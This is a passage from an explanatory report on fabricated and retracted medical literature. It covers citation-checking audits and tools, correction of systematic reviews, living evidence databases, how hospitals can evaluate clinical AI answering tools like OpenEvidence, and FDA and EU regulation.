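| PubMed Central papers | The open-access papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | A 10% random sample, 2020 to 2025 |
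| References checked | Only those with a PubMed number | Those with or without an identifier |
| What counts as invented | A reference that none of the databases contains | The rise in unmatched titles since language models spread |
| Rate in the second half of 2025 | About 0.013% of references | 0.27% of references |

The 0.013% rate is 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers divided by the average of 39 checked references per paper. The second audit's rate is about 20 times higher.

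The excluded references are probably the main reason for the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it. If the entire gap came from the excluded 23%, about 1.1% of those references would have to be invented. That is plausible, since the rate for all references on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science, was 1.91%.

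The second method could also overcount. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as databases taking longer to list new papers, would add to the excess. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, and the higher figure as a rough estimate of the overall scale. Only the Lancet method identifies individual references, so reviewers can't use the second audit to decide which papers to distrust.

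Zhao's team also found that invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. Peer review removed few of the invented references. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

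Neither audit can show what is happening now. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) at the end of November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Even if new papers contain fewer of them, those already published will remain until publishers correct or retract the papers that contain them.

### Tracing a claim

A review team should check that every reference exists and that the cited sources support at least every claim behind the review's conclusions. The registry and data checks apply to each included trial.

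1. **Does the paper exist?** Look up the DOI or PubMed number and compare the title, authors, journal and year with the reference. If they don't match, search for the title before concluding that someone invented it. Software can do all of this, but a person should review the mismatches.
2. **Does it support the claim?** Open the paper and find the passage. Software can locate likely passages and show them beside the claim. A person has to decide whether the population, treatment and outcome are the same, and whether the claim is stronger than the result.
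3. **Does the trial match its registration?** Software can fetch the entry, and a person should confirm that it describes the same trial. The trustworthiness assessment covers the rest of the comparison.
4. **Can anyone inspect the data?** Follow the link in the paper's data statement. Software can test the link and compare the number of records with the number of participants. Someone with statistical training has to examine the contents.

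The first check requires a record of the paper itself. A Google Scholar entry alone isn't enough, because some entries come only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao's team found a growing number of these that match no real publication. A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real either, since the paper with 18 invented references credited them to real urologists.

A wrong DOI is weak evidence that a reference was invented. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field in model-written references. Human errors are also common. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes, although 30 were invented.

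Automated checking costs a few cents per paper, according to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), but reviewing the false alarms takes much longer than running the check. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems with the other 33, some of which had wrong details and some of which they could not verify.

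| Checker | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references as often as faulty ones, so its flags did not help identify the faulty ones in this test. At RefChecker's rates, a review with 100 references and one invented one would get about 51 flags. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Many errors arose when the checkers extracted references from PDFs, so a team that exports its list from a reference manager may get fewer false alarms. HalluCiteChecker searches only databases that cover computing and related subjects, so it is unsuitable for a medical review.

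Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim is harder to automate. Zhao and colleagues think that citations of real papers for claims they don't make are more common than citations of invented papers, and say that reliable methods for detecting these mismatches are still under development.

The registry check can also catch a real registration number that belongs to a different trial. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on heart device with registration number for wrong trial* (2026) reports that the publisher of *EP Europace* is investigating a study of the Watchman FLX, a heart implant, for this reason. A program that tested only whether the number existed would have missed the error.

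### What provenance records prove

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a claim, paper or dataset. Several kinds of record make provenance easier to check, but each proves only a narrow fact.

A DOI or PubMed number proves that a publisher or database created a record, not that the study or the reference is real. Journals register DOIs for paper-mill articles just as they do for honest ones, and every invented reference in the Lancet audit carried a PubMed number. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis argues for changing how authors produce documents so that invented citations are hard to add and easy to check. One way would be for authors to supply only identifiers and let the journal's software fetch the other details.

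Journals that verify authors' identities usually rely on ORCID, a free registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. Having authors log in confirms that whoever controls each account agreed to be listed. This makes it harder to add people without their knowledge, but it doesn't show that they did any research. Paper-mill customers want the credit, so they will log in. Someone can also open an account under an invented name unless an institution confirms their identity.

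Trial registration proves that someone described a plan by a certain date. It lets readers detect later changes to the planned outcomes, but only if they compare the registry entry with the paper. Mo and colleagues cite the COMPare project, which made this comparison by hand for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Software doesn't yet do this at scale. A registry entry also doesn't prove that the trial took place, because someone can register an invented trial on time.

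When researchers deposit their data, others can rerun the analysis and look for copied records. The deposit also proves that the dataset existed at the time of upload, but not that the patients did, and a language model can now generate plausible individual participant data.

A digital signature is a code that software calculates from a file and a secret key. It proves that someone with the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the contents were true, so an author's signature on a finished spreadsheet adds little. It would be much more useful for the hospital's laboratory and pharmacy to sign their own records as they create them. Hospitals would have to install systems to do this, and it can't help with older trials.

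One person could obtain a registry entry, a DOI, an ORCID number and a deposited dataset for a trial that never happened. A review team should therefore give more weight to whether the records come from organisations that the authors don't control than to how many records there are.

### Correcting a published review

When a journal retracts a trial, the reviews that used it stay as they were until someone corrects them. The review's authors should first establish how they used the trial. If they pooled it, they rerun the affected analyses without it and redo the certainty ratings. A reasonable set of rules for what to publish is:

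| Effect of removing the trial | What the journal publishes |
|---|---|
| None, because the review only mentioned it | A correction to the sentence and the reference |
| The conclusion and certainty stay the same | A correction notice with the results before and after |
| The conclusion or certainty changes | An immediate warning, then a new version of the review |
| No trials remain | A notice withdrawing the conclusion and stating that there is no trustworthy evidence |

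The notice should have its own DOI and a link to the review, so that databases can connect them. The journal should keep the old version online for the record, with a warning on both the web page and the PDF. The authors also need to notify guideline groups that cite the review and anyone who has reused its pooled result, because correcting the review doesn't correct the documents that rely on it.

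Few reviews are corrected after a retraction. Mo and colleagues put the share at 5%, citing a randomised trial by Avenell and colleagues (2024), who alerted review and guideline authors who had cited retracted research and in some cases also contacted co-authors or editors. If the 5% describes reviews whose authors received an alert, lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. The University of Cambridge also reports that most reviews citing retracted papers remain uncorrected a year after notification.

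The likely obstacles are practical. By the time a journal retracts a trial, the review's funding has often ended and its authors have moved on. A correction takes time, earns them little credit and may overturn the review's main finding. If the review authors didn't publish their extracted data in a reusable form, others can't easily correct the review for them. Mo and colleagues say much of the burden falls on review authors who lack the tools, training and support, and they want databases, publishers and guideline developers to share it.

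The work also adds up quickly. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes Audit Clinical Evidence, a project that checks published trials. Its first two audits found 139 integrity violations. The flawed trials had been cited in 94 systematic reviews and 26 guidelines, and someone would have to read all 120 documents to learn which ones depended on those trials.

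### What automatic alerts could change

An automatic alert needs a machine-readable list of the studies that each review pooled. A plain reference list would cause many false alarms because it includes papers that the review only mentions. Software could compare the lists of pooled studies with retraction databases every day and notify the review's authors, the journal and any guideline group that relies on the review.

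Such alerts would reach many reviews that checks before publication cannot help, including about 525 of the 847 in the VITALITY study. But if only 5% of those 525 reviews' authors responded with a correction, about 26 reviews would be fixed.

Alerts would achieve more if they included some of the work needed to correct the review. If the review's data were in a standard format, software could rerun the analysis without the retracted trial and attach the new result to the alert. The journal could then post a provisional warning on the review's page without waiting for the authors.

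A person should still confirm the retraction before anyone changes the review's conclusion. Databases sometimes mark sound papers as retracted, as OpenAlex did, and a system that removed studies automatically could then drop those trials from every review that used them. Retraction alerts also don't cover false trials that journals haven't retracted.

### Living evidence databases

Sam Reynolds, Lynn Dicks and colleagues at Cambridge proposed a more radical change in *Nature* in July 2025. They want "a network of continually updated evidence databases, hosted by diverse institutions" (quoted in The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*) instead of separate reviews that go out of date. Each database would cover a broad subject and supply findings for any number of rapid reviews. AI would help gather, screen and index studies under human oversight.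 The system would automatically remove compromised studies and recalculate the results.

*Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, a 2025 post by a collaborator, explains why to use several hosts. Whoever controls one giant repository could erase it. A network would also let governments, especially in poorer countries, maintain collections that meet their own needs.

The main benefit would be that a team could correct a study's record once and have the change reach every review built on it. The main drawback would probably be the staff time required. If two people each spent 45 minutes on a trial, the median time in the INSPECT-SR user test, assessing 10,000 trials would take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. That could still take less time than having every review team assess the same trials again. The databases would also need access to full papers,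 and the collaborator's post describes needing a university library's help to negotiate this with publishers.

A false trial that passes screening would enter every review that draws on the shared database, which makes the database a more attractive target than any single review. Having several hosts protects against deletion, but not against false trials if the hosts copy one another's entries or screen with similar models. Similar models can miss the same papers, as they did in Thelwall's test.

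The hosts could limit this risk by having separate teams assess the trials that carry the most weight and by publishing the teams' disagreements. Each database should also log every addition and removal and the reason for it, so that users can restore a wrongly removed trial and identify the reviews that a false trial affected.

Parts of such a system already exist. Cochrane's *Reimagining evidence synthesis for a changing world* describes CENTRAL, a database of randomised trial records that Cochrane maintains with machine learning and volunteers. It also describes a plan to cover much more of the trials' primary data. Adding trustworthiness assessments to those records would be a useful early step, because reviewers could see what earlier teams had found and which questions each trial's authors had not answered.

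## Putting a clinical answering tool into use

Clinical answering tools already work much like the shared evidence databases that Reynolds and colleagues propose. One collection of papers supplies the answers to millions of questions, and nobody reassesses the papers for each answer. These tools are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or advice for patient care. The best documented is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified health professionals in the US and Canada and earns money from advertising.

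### How OpenEvidence chooses and shows its sources

Clinicians can ask OpenEvidence a question in ordinary language and include details of the patient's case. The tool retrieves papers and guidelines, and a language model writes a summary with linked references. It draws on free US government material and licensed content. In their review *OpenEvidence*, University of Toronto librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) list agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes cancer guidelines. According to OpenEvidence, the *New England Journal of Medicine* agreement covers everything that the journal and its sister titles have published since 1990.

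The company's ranking method is proprietary, but some references carry labels that give some idea of how it works. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains three of them. "Highly Relevant" means that the evidence can directly answer the question, "Top Journal" means a highly regarded journal such as *The Lancet*, and "New Research" means publication within the past year. None of these labels is evidence that a study is genuine. In June 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted COVID-19 papers whose authors could not vouch for the data. Journals have also had the least time to investigate new papers.

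In 2026 the company added EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence behind an answer with a letter. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, considering the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply. An A requires the best achievable designs, such as randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews. A B means moderate evidence with notable limitations, a C means limited evidence, and a D means case reports or laboratory work. A U means the software could not assign a grade.

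EvidenceGrade is an improvement for clinicians who would otherwise see a small case series and a large trial cited in the same way. But its published criteria, like a risk-of-bias form, don't include a check on whether each report is truthful, so an invented trial with 400 participants and a precise result would help an answer get an A.

A general chatbot with web search can open almost any page it finds, including blogs and advertising. OpenEvidence searches a narrower collection, which excludes much of that material but not the false trials in licensed journals. UpToDate, an older reference product that hospitals buy, differs from both in having topic pages by named authors who disclose their interests. Martyniuk and McNeil compared UpToDate with OpenEvidence on one question about cervical screening. UpToDate's page cited 74 references, while OpenEvidence's in-depth report cited 13 in April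 2026 and 23 when they repeated the question four weeks later. One question can't establish how much the answers usually vary, but a hospital should not assume that two clinicians who ask the same thing will see the same evidence.

### How many clinicians use it, and for what

A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users submitted 270 million queries in total, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions.

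A French-language summary of the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that a third of the queries were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. The study did not measure accuracy, and these interests matter less for counts of users than they would for accuracy results.

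Hospitals are now adopting the tool for all their staff. Fierce Healthcare reports that NewYork-Presbyterian is making it available at every hospital and care site, and that Sutter Health and Cedars-Sinai are building it into their electronic health records.

### Why a false study does different damage here

Systematic reviewers have months to appraise their studies, but a clinician gets an answer in seconds or minutes and may act on it the same day. Even clinicians who want to check the sources rarely have time to assess whether the studies are trustworthy.

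Unlike a meta-analysis, the answer also doesn't weight the trials. A false trial that would barely change a meta-analysis's result may be the only study cited for a sentence about the dose, making that sentence entirely dependent on it. A long reference list doesn't prevent this, because the other papers may support other sentences.

Clinicians are also least likely to notice an implausible result outside their own field, and many of their questions are about other fields. A cardiologist would probably question a trial in which a common heart drug halved deaths, but might accept an equally implausible claim about a skin treatment.

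Even rare errors matter with this many queries. About 140 million of the 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions. Nobody has measured how often false studies change the answers, but if they had changed one in 10,000 of the answers to those clinical queries, 14,000 would have been wrong.

However, a clinical answering tool can be much easier to correct than a review. Once a vendor removes a false paper from its index, later answers stop citing it. Removing the paper doesn't correct answers that clinicians have already read, and older reviews in the same index may still include the false trial in their pooled results.

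### What evaluations of source selection have found

OpenEvidence rarely, if ever, invents references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in the answers. They found no confirmed fabrications and three abstracts with attribution errors. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals. Because the study covered only 150 answers, up to 2% of answers could still contain an invented reference.

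Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. In the test by Labenbacher and colleagues, OpenEvidence also did poorly on direct questions about retracted papers.

The tool's sources also lean towards the US. In the cervical-screening comparison, 12 of the 13 references in the first OpenEvidence report were American, as were 19 of the 23 in the second. For *Promise or Precaution* (2026), 11 clinicians in six countries rated 80 sets of OpenEvidence results on ten common conditions. They judged about 88% to be completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for US locations matched management guidelines better than results for other countries did. The study was small and exploratory, and the raters were its authors. Still, hospitals outside the US have good reason to test whether the tool finds their national guidelines.

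Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI product. Their study is the best-known comparison of clinical tools with general models, but it did not examine sources. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and pointing out that the benchmark answers may have been in the general models' training data. Oermann stands by the study. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

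The most persuasive part of the *Nature Medicine* study used 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians ranked the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system wrote each one. An answer based on a fabricated trial could do well on all four if the judges also believed the trial. A hospital therefore can't use either study to decide which product is better protected against false literature.

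General chatbots with web search have a more basic problem, because they often link to businesses that sell treatments. In a study published in November 2026, Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto and received 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Only 3.7% led to government or other public institutions. Many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

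| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The chatbots were all asked about the same topic, and their figures ranged from 0.8% to 53%, which suggests that developers can do a great deal about which sources appear. But these figures only count links. A link to a clinic doesn't make an answer wrong, and Grok's low figure is not evidence that its answers were the most accurate.

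About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that sell applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, rather than stem cells. Snyder and colleagues believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in searches. If so, businesses are already writing pages to be retrieved on medical questions, although these are marketing pages, not false studies. Some of the clinics may have appeared because the questions mentioned autism.

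The chatbots' own text can also be poor on such topics. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a February 2025 test of five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects prone to misinformation.

### What to ask the vendor and what to monitor

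A hospital should get written answers to the questions below before it signs a contract, then check for itself that the answers remain true.

| Subject | Ask before adoption | Monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Which journals, guidelines and websites can the tool search? Which can it read only as abstracts? Can advertisers affect what it retrieves? | Whether the references in a sample of answers match the list |
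| Retractions | Which databases does the vendor check, and how often? Does it also check reviews that pooled a retracted trial? | Days from each retraction until the tool drops or flags the paper |
| Preprints | Does the tool use them, label them and replace them with the journal version? | Answers in which an unlabelled preprint is the main support |
| Incidents | Who handles reports, and how quickly? Can the vendor find every past answer that cited a given paper? | Number of reports, time to a reply, and what changed |
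| Updates | Will the vendor announce changes to the model, index and ranking? | Results of a fixed set of test questions |

To measure how long the tool keeps citing papers after they are retracted, the hospital picks 20 newly retracted papers in its specialties and asks a question on each paper's topic once a week. Papers that the tool never cites don't count. A week is a reasonable contract limit for the delay, because Retraction Watch updates its file on working days. The hospital should record the longest delay as well as the median, since one retracted trial that the tool misses can do more harm than 19 that it drops late.

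Incident reports need to include the full answer, its references and the time, because the tool may answer differently when someone tries to reproduce the problem. Being able to search past answers matters even more. If a journal retracts a trial of a blood thinner, the hospital needs to know which clinicians received answers in the past year that cited it. A vendor that keeps no record of past answers can't warn those clinicians, even if it corrects future answers.

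The fixed test could have 40 questions, ten of each kind:

- topics on which a journal has retracted an important trial
- questions that recent systematic reviews answered with "uncertain"
- common treatments covered by the country's own guidelines
- treatments for which the only support is a preprint or one small trial

Two clinicians agree on the acceptable answers in advance. Before adopting the tool, the hospital then runs all 40 questions three times to learn how much the answers vary without an update. Suppose the recommendation changes between runs for two questions. If it changes for nine after a later update, the model or its sources have probably changed, and someone should read those nine answers before clinicians rely on the new version.

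The hospital should also rerun the set every month, in case the vendor changes the tool without notice. *OpenEvidence Assessment* (2026), a guide to adopting the tool, warns that it can differ from month to month and advises users to judge each function separately. A hospital therefore shouldn't trust the tool to draft patient handouts just because it did well at literature search. Tests with planted documents need a closed copy of the tool and should be kept separate from the monthly checks.

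### One question worked through the list

A maternity unit might ask whether to use the Fetal Pillow, a balloon device that NICE stopped recommending after a journal retracted a trial of it.

The hospital first checks the tool's source list for the retraction notice, NICE's current recommendation and the remaining trials. A tool that has the retracted trial and NICE's old recommendation but not the newer documents will probably recommend the device.

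Next, a clinician asks the question in ordinary words without mentioning the retraction. The answer fails if it cites the retracted trial without a warning. It can also fail without citing the trial, if it reports a benefit from an older review that pooled the trial's data. Matching DOIs against a retraction database would not catch this, because the review itself is not retracted. The hospital therefore has to look for the trial in the lists of included studies in the reviews that the answer relies on.

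If the answer relies on a preprint, it should label the preprint as unreviewed and should not recommend the device on that evidence alone. If an obstetrician had already received the faulty answer, the hospital would send the incident report to the vendor and ask it to find other answers that cited the trial. The hospital would then contact the clinicians who had read those answers.

Finally, the question is added to the fixed set. An acceptable answer gives NICE's current position, mentions that a trial was retracted, and describes how much evidence remains. The clinicians who maintain the set check NICE's website before each run, because a new trial could change the correct answer.

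### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version issued on January 29, explains which software is exempt under a 2016 law. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart traces.
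2. It works from medical information, such as patient records, peer-reviewed studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A tool that answers clinicians' questions from published papers can meet all four criteria. It could become a device if it interpreted a scan or served patients directly. The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

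The guidance calls for considerable openness about sources. In one example, exempt software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and provides an explanation of how the developers selected the studies, the identity of the full reports and a summary of each study's strength. In another example, software that ranks depression treatments counts as a device partly because users can't see the full reports. A hospital should therefore ask whether its clinicians can open every paper that an answer cites, including paywalled ones.

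The guidance does not require developers to check whether those studies are genuine. It never mentions retraction, and it describes peer-reviewed literature as generally a "well-understood and accepted" source, which would cover many paper-mill articles. The closest it comes is a footnote to an example about drug labels, which advises developers to keep the information their software relies on up to date. The guidance is also non-binding. In practice, the fourth criterion leaves the check to the clinician, who can rarely detect a fabricated trial by reading it.

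New US rules may follow. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper is not guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Any new rules would cover devices, so a literature tool that meets the four criteria could remain outside them.

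The European Union has no equivalent of the four-part exemption. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device and usually falls into a class that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that only looks up general medical information is generally not a device. A vendor's marketing claims can therefore affect which rules apply, and a European hospital should ask for the product's stated purpose and its device class, if it has one.

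The regulation requires manufacturers to appraise the published evidence that their own device is safe and works, but not every paper the device might later cite to a clinician. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer by requiring high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be protected against data poisoning where appropriate. Those duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. They are also aimed at deliberate attacks on AI systems, so they would not clearly cover an ordinary fabricated trial in a respected journal. Like the FDA guidance, neither European law sets a deadline for acting on a retraction, so a hospital that wants one has to put it in the contract.
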